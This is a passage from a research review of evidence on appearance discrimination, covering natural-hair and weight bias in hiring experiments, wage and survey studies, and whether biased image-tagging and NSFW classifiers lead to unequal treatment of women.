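Experiments on hair test a more specific prejudice than those on beauty, and they ask participants to make something like a hiring decision. *The Natural Hair Bias in Job Recruitment* (Koval and Rosette, 2020) reports four studies in which participants acted as recruiters. Natural hair means styles such as afros, twists, braids and locks, rather than straightened hair.

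*Black women with natural hair face biases from potential employers* (Reynolds, 2020) describes the first experiment, in which 480 people rated job applicants from their Facebook profiles. The applicants were Black women with natural or straightened hair and white women with curly or straight hair. Participants rated Black women with natural hair as the least professional and competent, and were least likely to recommend them for an interview.

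That study showed each hairstyle on different women, so their faces could have affected the ratings. The second study removed this problem by showing the same women with several hairstyles, and natural hair still lowered their ratings. *Research Suggests Bias Against Natural Hair Limits Job Opportunities for Black Women*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an experiment in which two groups evaluated the same Black candidate. The group that saw her with straight hair considered her more polished, refined and respectable, and recommended her more strongly.

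Reports differ on whether white women are also rated lower for having curly hair. Reynolds notes that participants in the first study rated curly-haired white women as less professional than straight-haired ones, but Daily Herald's *Black women's natural hair may hinder job prospects, study finds* reports that white women received the same ratings whatever their hair. If Reynolds is right, part of the bias is a general preference for straight hair, although Black women with natural hair still fared worst.

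Participants penalised natural hair when recruiting for a consulting firm, but when they recruited for an advertising agency, it affected neither rated professionalism nor recommendations for interview. A further study replicated this. Rosette and Koval suggest that advertising is more creative and has looser dress norms. The participants seem to have applied what they took to be the employer's dress code, so the same label, such as "afro", could harm an applicant in one setting but not another.

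In earlier experiments, reported in *Hair penalties*, Opie and Phillips (2015) also found that Afrocentric hair made Black women seem more dominant and less professional. They expected Black participants to judge these traits more harshly than white participants, so they compared the two groups. This kind of bias could also come from recruiters who are not white.

*By a Hair's Difference* (Cielto, Ariana and colleagues, 2025) later measured behaviour. In the experiment, 1,100 white men, with an average age of about 26, talked by video with a Black woman whose hair was either straight or natural. The men spent significantly more time talking to her when her hair was straight, but the conference abstract doesn't include the size of the difference. Chatting with a stranger is also very different from a job interview. However, the men gave up their own time, whereas participants in the recruitment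 studies only had to tick a box.

None of the recruitment studies used real vacancies, so they show a bias in ratings but not how many interviews applicants lose because of it. Field experiments in hiring would be needed to measure that. Rosette notes that some organisations have reduced similar biases through blinding, which means hiding names and other clues to race or gender from recruiters, but stresses that people must first know the hair bias exists. Image-tagging software could undermine blinding. If it added "braids" to an applicant's record, a recruiter who never saw the photograph would still learn about her hair.

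### Words for body weight

The hair studies varied a woman's appearance, but research on weight terms tests labelling more directly by varying the words used to describe people. In *What's in a Name?* (2011), Brochu and Esses compared the labels "fat" and "overweight" and found more negative attitudes towards people described as fat.

The word itself may not cause all of that difference. Without a picture, readers have to imagine the person, and "fat" may suggest a larger body than "overweight" does. They would then be reacting to the imagined size as well as the word. Showing everyone the same photograph with different words would separate the two reactions, and would also be closer to what a tagger does.

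Other studies examine which terms people prefer to hear. Puhl's *What words should we use to talk about weight?* (2020), a review of 33 studies, found that people generally prefer neutral terms such as "weight", and that "fat" and "obese" are among the least acceptable. Preferences vary, and some people use "fat" as a plain description of themselves. A developer can use these studies to identify labels that are likely to offend, but not labels that make an employer or a doctor treat someone worse, because an inoffensive word can still evoke a stereotype.

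Georgetown Lombardi Comprehensive Cancer Center's *New Study Examines Stigma Toward Women Who Lose Weight Using GLP-1 Medications* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how much a short description can change people's view of a woman's weight. The 402 participants were Black and white American women aged 30 to 49 who reported being overweight or having obesity. Each read about a woman called Evette, who had lost 15 per cent of her body weight either through diet and exercise or with a GLP-1 drug, such as Ozempic or Wegovy. A photograph showed Evette as either Black or white.

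Participants judged Evette more harshly when she had used the drug, on measures that included dislike, blame and wanting to keep their distance from her. Those who considered the drug a shortcut judged her most harshly. She lost the same amount of weight in both versions, so the text about how she lost it caused the difference.

To the researchers' surprise, participants also stigmatised Evette more when she was white. This result comes from comparing two photographs, which the researchers had tested beforehand to check that people perceived the two women alike. Some difference between the faces could still have contributed. The participants' own race did not significantly affect how they judged Evette when she had used the drug.

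The experiment tested a claim about conduct, a kind of claim that a tagger would not normally produce. Some chatbots, however, have described heavy people as "lazy" or "sedentary" based only on a picture. The participants' reaction to a supposed shortcut suggests that words implying a lack of effort may matter more than words for size. The experiment did not compare weight terms, so its results don't establish whether "obese" does more harm than "overweight".

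### What the experiments changed

A label's own effect is the difference it makes to judgements of one picture:

effect of a label = rating of a photograph with the label − rating of the same photograph without it

Most of the research on beauty and hair measures something else:

effect of an appearance = rating of one photograph − rating of another

The table sorts the main experiments by what the researchers varied.

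| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Dion and colleagues | Photographs of different people | No label |
| Gulati and colleagues | A filter on photographs of the same people | No label |
| Koval and Rosette | Photographs of women with different hair | No label |
| Heflick and Goldenberg | An instruction to think about looks | A label that directs attention |
| Lake and colleagues | Words about a candidate's looks | A label without a picture |
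| Hayes and colleagues | Words about a candidate's clothes, and the candidate's sex | A label without a picture |
| Brochu and Esses | "Fat" or "overweight" | A label without a picture |
| GLP-1 experiment | A claim about weight loss, and the photograph | A caption beside a picture |

The recruiters in the natural-hair studies reacted to hair they could see, not to labels, so the studies don't show that the label "afro" harms Black women. If the recruiters had also read the word "afro", they might have reacted more strongly or exactly as before. The studies are better evidence that people already hold a prejudice that a label could help them act on, for example if an employer searched or sorted applicants by hairstyle without looking at the pictures.

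A correct label such as "black hair" gives no new information to a reader who can see the picture. The most plausible way it could still do harm is by drawing attention to a woman's looks, as in the Palin experiment. But participants in that experiment had to write about a woman's looks, whereas a reader may barely notice a two-word label.

Labels such as "attractive" and "overweight" can influence people more than labels that only describe what is visible, because they add a judgement or a guess. *What is good is beautiful (and what isn't, isn't)* (He et al., 2022) found that people judged faces as more attractive after learning that the person was morally good, and as less attractive after learning the opposite. The tag "intelligent", which Clarifai's tagger gave almost only to men, might therefore make a man look more attractive to readers who believe the software.

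## Hiring experiments, wage data and long-term studies of appearance discrimination

The participants in the natural-hair studies only played the role of recruiters. To find out what employers do when filling real jobs, economists send them invented applications. Other researchers look for the effects of appearance in pay data, surveys of people's experiences and studies that follow the same people for years.

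### Invented applicants and real vacancies

In a correspondence test, researchers send applications from fictitious people to advertised jobs and count the invitations to interview, known as callbacks. The applicants have equivalent education and experience, so the researchers can attribute a difference in callbacks to the one trait they varied. To test appearance, they vary the photograph, which works only where applicants commonly attach one. *Automatically Activated Stereotypes and Differential Treatment Against the Obese in Hiring* (Rooth, 2008) reports that, according to some Swedish recruiters, about one application in five came with a photograph.

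In 2006, Rooth applied for 985 jobs in Stockholm and Gothenburg across seven occupations, including nursing, accounting and shop work. Each employer received two equally good applications, one with a photo of a normal-weight face and one with a photo of a face edited to look obese.

| Employer's response | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Invited both | 130 | 118 |
| Invited only the normal-weight applicant | 56 | 63 |
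| Invited only the obese applicant | 24 | 28 |
| Invited neither | 317 | 249 |
| Callback rate, normal weight | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| Callback rate, obese | 29.2% | 31.9% |

The rates are calculated from the counts, so the rate for normal-weight men, for example, is (130 + 56) / 527 ≈ 35.3 per cent. Obese men received about 17 per cent fewer callbacks than normal-weight men, and obese women about 19 per cent fewer than normal-weight women.

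In Rooth's experiment, 119 employers invited only the normal-weight applicant, while 52 invited only the obese applicant. A single rejection doesn't prove that an employer discriminated, because the employer may have preferred the other application for another reason, such as its layout. But Rooth assigned the photographs at random, so such reasons should favour each applicant about equally often and can't easily explain the difference.

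In an earlier version of the study, *Evidence of Unequal Treatment in Hiring against Obese Applicants* (2007), the gap was wider in occupations with more customer contact. Rooth tentatively suggested that employers expected customers to object to obese staff, or took obesity as a sign of poorer performance. Yet those occupations employed a larger share of obese people than the others.

### Separating weight from looks

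Editing a face to make it heavier also lowers its attractiveness ratings, so an employer who rejects the edited applicant may be reacting to weight or to attractiveness. Rooth (2009), in *Obesity, Attractiveness, and Differential Treatment in Hiring*, accounted for each photograph's attractiveness rating and concluded that attractiveness drove the hiring gap for men and obesity drove it for women.

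That kind of adjustment works badly when weight and attractiveness ratings are closely correlated. The correlation was 0.87 in a Spanish experiment, *Weight, Attractiveness, and Gender When Hiring* (Goulão, Lacomba and colleagues, 2023), so the team used an extra set of photographs instead. A graphic artist first edited pictures of fairly attractive people of normal weight to make them look overweight, but not obese. The extra set showed other people of normal weight whose attractiveness ratings were similar to those of the edited faces, or slightly lower. The team sent one application for each of 3,155 jobs in 2017 and 2018.

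| Photograph | Callbacks, men | Callbacks, women |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weight, more attractive | 17.3% | 14.6% |
| The same people, edited to look overweight | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| Other people, normal weight, less attractive | 12.9% | 17.5% |

Overweight men did no worse than normal-weight men with similar looks, but both groups did worse than the more attractive men. Spanish employers therefore seem to have reacted to men's looks rather than their weight, which agrees with Rooth's finding for Sweden.

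The results for women are harder to interpret. The less attractive women of normal weight received the most callbacks, but their lead of 2.9 points over the more attractive women could easily be due to chance. In occupations where most workers are men, overweight women received about 6 points fewer callbacks than normal-weight women with similar looks. Goulão and colleagues conclude that women face penalties for both weight and beauty, which is stronger than the evidence allows because they had not planned to split the results by occupation. The extra set also shows different people, who might look friendlier or more reliable as well as less attractive.

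Goulão and colleagues summarise earlier tests, which also had mixed results for women. In Italy, the obesity gap was about as large as in Sweden, and similar for men and women. In Mexico, obese women had to send 37 per cent more applications than normal-weight women to get as many callbacks, but there was no clear gap for men. In China, unattractive women had to send 41 per cent more applications than attractive ones, and unattractive men 24 per cent more. In Israel, attractive men received more callbacks than plainer men, but attractive women had no such advantage.

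*The Labor Market Return to an Attractive Face* (2012) reports that attractive applicants in Buenos Aires received 36 per cent more responses than unattractive ones. The gap was similar for men and women. The research centre J-PAL gives the underlying rates as 10.3 and 7.6 per cent, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. At these rates, an attractive applicant would need about 10 applications for each expected callback and an unattractive one about 13, a smaller practical difference than the 36 per cent figure may suggest.

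### Recruiters' stereotypes and the trend in weight bias

Rooth also wanted to know whether the recruiters' own stereotypes predicted their decisions. Some months after the hiring test, 153 of the recruiters took an implicit association test, which measures how readily someone links two ideas. They sorted faces and words on a computer as fast as they could. In one part of the test, obese faces shared a category with words such as "lazy", and in another with words such as "efficient". In a standard way of scoring such tests, the difference in speed gives the result:

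*D* = (average time for the counter-stereotypical pairings − average time for the stereotypical pairings) / standard deviation of the times

A score of 0 means that someone is equally fast at both. An obese applicant's chance of a callback was about 8 percentage points lower when the recruiter's score was one standard deviation higher. When Rooth asked the recruiters directly, 56 per cent said they would rather hire a person of normal weight, but their answers did not predict whom they had invited.

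The link between recruiters' implicit stereotypes and their choices is a reason to pay attention to implicit bias as well as openly stated opinions, but it rests on fewer than a quarter of the 679 recruiters Rooth tried to include. It is also a correlation. Rooth assigned the photographs at random but could not do the same with the stereotypes, so some other difference between the recruiters may explain their choices.

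Implicit weight bias has changed far less than some other biases. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022) analysed more than seven million tests that Americans took on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020. In that time, implicit bias against gay people fell by about 65 per cent and implicit bias against Black people by about a quarter, but implicit weight bias showed little or no lasting change. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, the first paper in the series, covers 2007 to 2016 and reports that implicit weight bias moved away from neutrality over those years.

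In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) extended the series to 2024 and about 9.5 million respondents. They measured explicit bias by asking people which of two groups they preferred, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Bias | Change in implicit bias, 2007–2024 | Change in explicit bias, 2007–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | −61% | −86% |
| Race | −24% | −102% |
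| Skin tone | −12% | −66% |
| Age | +1% | −33% |
| Disability | +8% | −42% |
| Body weight | +13% | −33% |

The figure of −102 per cent means the average stated preference passed neutrality and ended slightly in favour of Black people. The average stated preference for thin people fell from 0.96 to 0.65 but was still the strongest explicit bias of the six.

Measured implicit weight bias rose 13 per cent, from 0.42 to 0.48, but part of the rise could reflect a change in the test's pictures. In 2010, the website replaced the faces with silhouettes of bodies. Charlesworth and colleagues judged the results before and after the change similar enough to combine, but it is safer to conclude that implicit weight bias has not fallen than that it has risen.

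All six biases have grown since 2021. Explicit weight bias rose by 11 per cent in four years, and by 31 per cent among the youngest respondents. Respondents either volunteered or were told to take the tests for a course or a job, and they are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the data to keep the mix of respondents constant, which makes the trend in bias more reliable than its measured level.

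### Looks, weight and pay

In *Beauty and the Labor Market* (1994), the economists Hamermesh and Biddle compared earnings using two American household surveys and one Canadian one in which interviewers had rated people's looks. Plain people earned 5 to 10 per cent less than average-looking people, and good-looking people earned somewhat more than average-looking people. The differences were at least as large for men as for women. Most of the gap remained among people in the same occupation, so it could not be fully explained by good-looking people choosing jobs in which looks are useful. Hamermesh and Biddle took this as a sign of discrimination by employers.

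Looks may get credit in such data for something else that raises pay. Suppose that pay depends on looks and confidence, but the survey recorded only looks. The estimate is then:

estimated effect of looks = true effect of looks + (effect of confidence × difference in confidence between good-looking and plain people)

If each point of confidence raises pay by 10 per cent, and good-looking people average 0.3 points more confidence, then estimating the effect of looks on pay without adjusting for confidence will give a result that is 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points too high. Health and social class can bias the estimate in the same way. Good health improves both looks and productivity, and children of richer parents may get better dental care as well as better jobs. Pay can also affect the rating of a person's looks, because an interviewer who visits a well-paid person may notice good clothes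 and an expensive home.

Later researchers have tried to remove these influences, with conflicting results. In *Facial Attractiveness and Lifetime Earnings* (2015), Scholz and Sicinski had people rate men's high-school yearbook photographs, which were taken before the men's careers could have affected their looks. The better-looking men earned more in their mid-thirties and early fifties, even after adjustment for intelligence, family background and signs of confidence.

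*Is There Really a Beauty Premium or an Ugliness Penalty on Earnings?* (Kanazawa and Still, 2018) found that the earnings premium for attractive people disappeared after adjustment for health, intelligence and personality. The data came from a large American study that had followed people from adolescence. People rated very unattractive also earned more than those rated merely unattractive, which a simple theory of discrimination would not predict.

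Adjusting for more traits doesn't always make an estimate of how looks affect pay more accurate. Social expectancy theory holds that attractive children grow confident because adults expect more of them. If that is right, unequal treatment affects pay partly through confidence, and an analysis that adjusts for confidence will understate the total effect of looks. Survey data alone can't show how much of a person's confidence arose this way.

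Goulão and colleagues note that studies in the United States and Europe find a sizeable pay penalty for obese women, while results for men are mixed and in some settings heavier men earn more. In *The Impact of Obesity on Wages* (2004), Cawley found that a white American woman who weighed about 65 pounds more than another earned about 9 per cent less. Cawley attributed the gaps in other groups mostly to differences the survey had not recorded.

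In *Body Size, Skills, and Income* (2014), Lundborg, Nystedt and Rooth studied 150,000 men who had brothers in Sweden's military enlistment records. Comparing brothers removes much of the influence of family background. Men who had been overweight or obese as teenagers earned less as adults, but much of the gap reflected weaker skills at enlistment. Bullying or low expectations at school may have weakened some of those skills, so the result does not rule out unequal treatment earlier in life.

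### What people report about their own treatment

Surveys can cover experiences that don't appear in pay data, such as insults from strangers or remarks from doctors. A meta-analysis cited in *Weight discrimination and cardiometabolic health in underrepresented US adults* (Gerend and Lu, 2026) found that nearly 20 per cent of people with a body mass index of 30 to 34.9, and over 40 per cent of those with an index of 35 or more, reported experiencing weight discrimination in their lifetime.

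Frequently cited figures on hair discrimination come from the *CROWN 2023 Workplace Research Study*, a survey of about 3,000 American women that Dove and LinkedIn published in 2023. About two-thirds of the Black women said they had changed their hair for a job interview, and a quarter believed they had been denied an interview because of their hair. Dove sells hair products and campaigns for the CROWN Acts, so it has an interest in the result.

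Such figures can overcount or undercount discrimination. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason. Real people in the position of Rooth's obese applicants could not have known that the same employer had invited someone thinner. Others may blame their weight or hair for a rejection that had another cause. The share of women who change their hair still measures a burden, because they spend time and money on it even if the employer would not have minded. The American Public Health Association's *Discriminatory beauty standards have health costs for women of color* also describes possible harm to health from chemicals in hair and personal care products.

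Gerend and Lu also studied whether weight discrimination is linked to illness. They surveyed 2,632 American adults aged 18 to 64 online in 2021. They set quotas for under-represented groups because most earlier research had concentrated on white people. Over two-thirds of the respondents were Black or Hispanic, and 29 per cent belonged to a sexual minority (Gerend, Lu and Teets, 2025, *Weight stigma and mental health in a racially and ethnically diverse sample*).

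Respondents rated how often they had experienced ten situations because of their weight, from 0 (never) to 3 (multiple times). They also reported whether a health professional had ever told them they had any of six conditions: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, a heart condition, kidney disease, a stroke or diabetes. Each extra point on the discrimination scale was associated with 0.57 more conditions, after adjustment for body mass index, age, income and other characteristics. The association was stronger in men (0.72) than in women (0.39). Smoking, drinking and poor sleep accounted for only about a tenth of the association.

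Each participant answered all the questions at one time, so illness may have come before the discrimination. One of the ten situations is a doctor recommending a diet to a patient who came about something else. People with diabetes or high blood pressure see doctors more often, so they have more chances to hear that advice.

Two other results suggest that some respondents may have answered carelessly. Eight per cent reported a stroke, although their average age was 37 and only about 3 per cent of all American adults have had one. Body mass index was not associated with the number of conditions in the adjusted analysis, which is surprising because the conditions included diabetes and high blood pressure. People who tick "yes" indiscriminately would inflate the link between discrimination and illness and weaken the link between weight and illness.

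Gerend and Lu cite experiments that provide better evidence for part of the theory. In these, exposure to weight discrimination raised people's blood pressure and levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Surveys of other groups also suggest a link between discrimination and poor health. *Internalized weight stigma, metabolic syndrome, and inflammation in postmenopausal women with obesity* describes a survey of 1,365 heavier adults, in which those who reported discrimination were more likely to have metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for diabetes and heart disease. A causal link is plausible, but neither a brief rise in blood pressure nor a correlation in a survey establishes that discrimination causes disease.

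### Where the methods disagree

Results differ most between methods on whether women or men suffer more. Pay data show a weight penalty more consistently for women than for men. Callback gaps were similar for both sexes in Sweden and Italy, appeared only for women in Mexico, and were clear overall only for men in Spain. In Gerend and Lu's survey, the association with illness was stronger in men.

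These results can all be correct, because they concern different stages of life and different kinds of loss. Rooth's and Goulão's invented applicants were well qualified and aged about 25 to 31, and the tests ended at the invitation to interview. Wages also reflect schooling, promotion and choice of occupation, but pay data leave out people without jobs. If every employer in a town refused to interview heavy women, those women would be missing from the data.

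National rules may also affect whether employers discriminate in hiring or in pay. Rooth argues that Swedish employers are more likely to discriminate in hiring, because wages in Sweden vary little and dismissing people is difficult. Where employers have more freedom to set pay, an obese woman might be hired but paid less. Comparing callbacks in one country with wages in another can therefore make the two labour markets look more different than they are.

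Correspondence tests give the strongest evidence that employers themselves treat people differently, because the researchers control everything the employer sees. They don't show how much income an applicant loses, since someone who misses one interview may get an equally good job the following week or remain unemployed for a year. Multiplying a callback gap by an average salary would not solve this problem, because nobody knows how often the missed interviews would have led to jobs. Pay data measure income, but researchers can't tell from them how much of a pay gap is due to discrimination.

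### Girls whom others called "too fat"

The hiring tests and pay studies concern visible bodies and faces, while *Weight Labeling and Obesity* (Hunger and Tomiyama, 2014) examined the effect of being labelled "too fat". It used data from a project that had followed 1,213 Black and 1,166 white American girls from age 10 to 19. At the start, staff measured each girl's height and weight and asked whether people such as parents, siblings, friends, other children and teachers had told her she was "too fat". About 58 per cent of the girls named at least one person.

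The girls who had heard the label were more likely to be obese at 19. Hunger and Tomiyama adjusted for body mass index at age 10, household income, parents' education, race and the age at which the girl's periods began. After that, the odds of obesity were 1.66 times as high for the labelled girls, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.20 to 2.30. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

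odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose 20 per cent of the girls without the label became obese. Their odds would be 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.66 gives odds of 0.415 for the labelled girls. Their chance of obesity would be 0.415 / 1.415, or about 29 per cent, which is about 9 percentage points higher.

The label came years before the outcome, so obesity at 19 can't have caused the labeling. Gerend and Lu's survey could not rule out this kind of reverse causation. But unlike the photographs in Rooth's experiment, the label was not assigned at random, and the girls who heard it may already have been on course to gain more weight.

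A small difference of this kind would be enough. In the same analysis, body mass index at age 10 had an odds ratio of 1.70, apparently for each extra point, so the label predicted later obesity about as strongly as one extra point did. Two ten-year-olds with the same index can differ in body fat and in how fast they are gaining weight, and a mother may notice differences that a single measurement does not capture. Hunger and Tomiyama also did not adjust for the parents' weight or what the family ate.

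The odds ratio was 1.62 when the label came from relatives and 1.40 when it came from others. Relatives' words may hurt more, but relatives also share genes and meals with the girl. Labels from people outside the family are a better test of the label's effect because those people mostly don't share either with her. However, the confidence interval for that result runs from 1.01 to 1.94, which barely excludes no association, so the comparison is inconclusive.

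UCLA Health's press release on the study, *Simply being called 'fat' makes young girls more likely to become obese* (2014), presents the finding as cause and effect. It also reports that the likelihood of obesity rose with the number of people who had used the label. One would expect this pattern if the label did harm, but more people may also comment on a girl who is visibly heavier or gaining weight quickly.

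Hunger and Tomiyama suggest that being called too fat causes stress, which leads some girls to overeat. In the same project, they found that girls who had been called too fat later reported more disordered eating (*Weight Labeling and Disordered Eating Among Adolescent Girls*, 2018). This makes the explanation more believable, though unmeasured differences between families could affect both eating and weight.

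Randomly telling some children that they are fat would be unethical, so better evidence would have to come from closer comparisons, such as between sisters with similar measured body fat, only one of whom had been called fat. Even then, the evidence would concern what girls hear about their own bodies, often from a parent or a friend, whereas a person in a photograph might never see the tag attached to it.

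## Evidence on whether machine labels lead to unequal treatment

A label on a photograph can harm the person pictured even if they never see it, because other people or programs may use it. For example, a website might hide pictures labelled as sexual. Showing that uneven labelling leads to unequal treatment requires evidence that a system labels one group more often than another, that someone sees the label or a program uses it, and that people in that group are treated worse as a result.

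These steps multiply. If each use of a label costs women and men the same, then:

gap in treatment = (women's labelling rate − men's labelling rate) × chance that anyone or anything uses the label × average loss per use

Suppose a tagger returns "hairstyle" for 55 per cent of pictures of women and 5 per cent of pictures of men. Suppose also that one viewer in 100 reads the tag, and that reading it lowers the viewer's opinion of the person by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The tag then lowers the average opinion of women by only 0.0015 points more than that of men (0.50 × 0.01 × 0.3), which is negligible. But a filter that hides every picture tagged "hairstyle" would hide 55 per cent of the pictures of women and 5 per cent of the pictures of men.

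### Programs that act on a label

The best-documented case concerns "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell software that checks pictures for nudity or sexual content, and social media companies can use it to block pictures or show them to fewer people. The journalists Mauro and Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs of women and men through these tools for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023).

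Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96 per cent for raciness and a similar picture of two men 14 per cent. It also labelled a photograph of a pregnant belly sexually suggestive with 90 per cent confidence, and a medical photograph of a breast examination explicitly sexual with 82 per cent confidence.

The journalists then posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the picture of the women got 8 views and the picture of the men got 655. Earlier, Mauro had posted a text with a picture of two women in tube tops and got 29 views in an hour, instead of the usual 1,000 or so. The same text with a different picture got 849.

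These gaps are too large to dismiss, but the raciness score may not have caused them. LinkedIn did not confirm that it had limited either post. If its feed shows a post to a few people first and spreads it further when they respond, a small difference in early clicks could also grow into a large difference in views. A better test would use many accounts and many pairs of pictures that people like equally but the software scores differently.

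Microsoft's tool also scored photos of Mauro, giving less than 22 per cent to Mauro bare-chested in long trousers, 97 per cent to Mauro in a bra, and 99 per cent to Mauro holding the bra to one side. No woman was in the pictures, so the software evidently reacted to the bra. A filter that treats bras the same way on everyone could satisfy conditional demographic parity and still hide far more pictures of women, because women wear nearly all the bras. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer told the journalists that its initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false alarms for women.

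Instagram confirmed to Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of childbirth and breastfeeding, that it was removing some of her pictures and keeping others out of the section where users discover new accounts. Wood finds all her customers through Instagram and described 2022 as her worst year for business. The commercial tools rated some of her pictures as racy or explicit, but it is unclear whether a machine label or a user's complaint led to the restrictions, because Instagram's owner, Meta, declined to comment.

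The LinkedIn posts therefore come with known scores but no confirmed restriction, while Wood's pictures come with a confirmed restriction but no known cause.

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) provides firmer evidence on the labels and on how other programs use them. The study tested three programs that flag pictures as "not safe for work" on two collections of photographs that it treated as containing nothing unsuitable. All three wrongly flagged women more often than men. The largest gap was 17.9 percentage points, for a CLIP-based classifier tested on 11,106 pictures from the web.

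The classifier flagged about 7.5 per cent of that collection overall. If this figure covers the same 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men, the two rates follow from:

(4,037 × women's rate + 7,069 × men's rate) / 11,106 = 7.5%

women's rate − men's rate = 17.9 points

In a loosely filtered web collection, the programs flagged about 19 per cent of women and 1 per cent of men. Some of that gap may arise because the collection could contain more women than men in swimwear. The gap was smaller in the other collection, COCO. But most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. Many of the few men whom the programs flagged looked feminine or gender-nonconforming.

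One of the three programs is the safety checker in a version of Stable Diffusion. It compares the embedding of each generated picture with the embeddings of 17 undisclosed concepts. If any match is close enough, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the picture. The checker itself acts on the label, so the label's use does not have to be inferred from view counts. If the bias in photographs carries over to generated pictures, users who ask for harmless pictures of women will get more black rectangles than those who ask for pictures of men.

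Dataset builders have used similar programs to filter training pictures. This can reduce the number of ordinary pictures of women that later models learn from, though no identifiable woman loses anything. Artists may lose visibility. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) found gender bias in three such classifiers tested on artistic nudes.

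Biased scores can also mislead people who use them as evidence. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) reports that Google's image search returned racier pictures for "Brazilian women" and "Thai women" than for "American women". The journalists measured raciness with Google's own software. If that software gives some groups higher scores than others for the same clothes and poses, part of the difference comes from the measurement rather than the search engine.

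Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that computer vision causes allocative harm less often than other software, because organisations don't typically use it to distribute jobs or resources. Content filters are an exception because they distribute visibility, which is a resource for anyone who finds customers online.

Evidence from hiring software is less direct. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) mentions Amazon's abandoned résumé program, which favoured men because of gendered patterns in the language of applications. The program processed text, so it is evidence that hiring software can discriminate through indirect clues, but not that employers sort applicants by appearance labels.

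### People who see the output

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues tested whether the pictures people find online change their beliefs. They asked 423 American adults to search Google. Participants in one group each searched for pictures of 22 occupations, those in another each searched for descriptions of 22 occupations in news articles, and a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Participants uploaded what they found, then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

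The researchers compared how far the ratings were from zero, regardless of which gender they favoured. People who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from zero than either of the other groups did. For "model", the average rating was −0.62 after searching for pictures and −0.32 after searching for text.

The effect is real but modest. The uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts, while the ratings differed by 0.06, about a seventh as much. In an implicit association test, people who had searched for pictures linked men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the control group did, including three days later, but not significantly more strongly than people who had searched for texts. Guilbeault and colleagues treat the implicit results as only suggestive.

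The experiment applies more directly to image generators than to taggers. A generator that draws nearly all executives as men shows its users the same kind of material as a one-sided picture search, whereas a tag such as "brown hair" is a phrase attached to one picture and contains no information about who does which job. The text searches had no detectable effect, but the news descriptions revealed gender much less often than the pictures did, so this result doesn't show that words are harmless.

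The participants also reported beliefs about occupations, and nobody measured how they treated women or men. Alvero and colleagues' experiment was more relevant to treatment and appearance. People who had seen very attractive generated faces chose fewer job candidates for interview, but that experiment didn't involve labels either.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed 1.4 million online images and videos and found that they portray women as younger than men, especially in high-status occupations. Someone who learns from such pictures what surgeons look like might expect most surgeons to be men and female surgeons to be young.

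*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that is closer to tagging because it involves a program's mistakes about what a photograph contains. The researchers first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects they associated with women or men. They counted an object as stereotyped if more than half of the people asked about it agreed, and only 13 objects qualified. Seventeen of 20 people linked hair driers with women, but participants rated this the least harmful of the stereotypes about women that the researchers went on to test, and the link with ovens the most harmful.

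Other participants then saw invented results from a phone's photo search, in which the researchers had randomly varied the errors. Some saw pictures of women wrongly returned for "oven", for instance, while others saw mistakes that matched no stereotype. The stereotyped mistakes barely changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards women, but participants reported feeling worse about these mistakes than about the others, and women more so than men.

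The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect on beliefs, but it doesn't rule out a gradual effect from seeing thousands of such results over several years. It also tested false labels for objects, whereas the labels on the congressional portraits were mostly true and described the people themselves. Hunger and Tomiyama's study of girls called "too fat" examined labels for people, but the girls heard them from people they knew.

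A direct test would show everyone the same portrait and randomly vary the tags beside it: none, "brown hair", "spokesperson" or "attractive". Participants would learn that software had produced the tags and would then rate the person or choose whom to interview. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group would need about:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

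Detecting an effect as large as the one in the Sarah Palin experiment, about 0.37, would require only 115 people per group. A two-word tag probably has a smaller effect, and detecting one of 0.1 would require about 1,570 per group. The test would also need portraits of men to show whether the same tag harms women more than men.

### Whether uneven description is harmful in itself

Katzman and colleagues argue that the pattern of labels is itself harmful, regardless of what readers do next and even when every tag is correct. In their view, the few tags a tagger produces amount to a statement about what matters in the picture, and companies often intend people to read them. If the tags describe work for men and looks for women, they repeat the stereotype that a woman's appearance is the important thing about her.

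They distinguish stereotyping from demeaning, which means presenting a group as less worthy of respect. The distinction explains how Kyriakou and colleagues can be right to complain both that women get too many attractiveness labels and that Black people get too few. Too many can stereotype women as decorative, while too few can demean Black people by implying that they are less beautiful. A developer can't fix both problems just by changing the overall number of these labels, because raising it makes the stereotyping worse and lowering it may leave the demeaning untouched.

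The argument has an empirical version and a moral one. Katzman and colleagues mostly give the empirical version, that tags lower a group's standing in society by affecting what people notice and believe. This version needs the same evidence as the claim about unequal treatment, and that evidence is missing. Wang, Bai and colleagues' results count somewhat against the empirical version.

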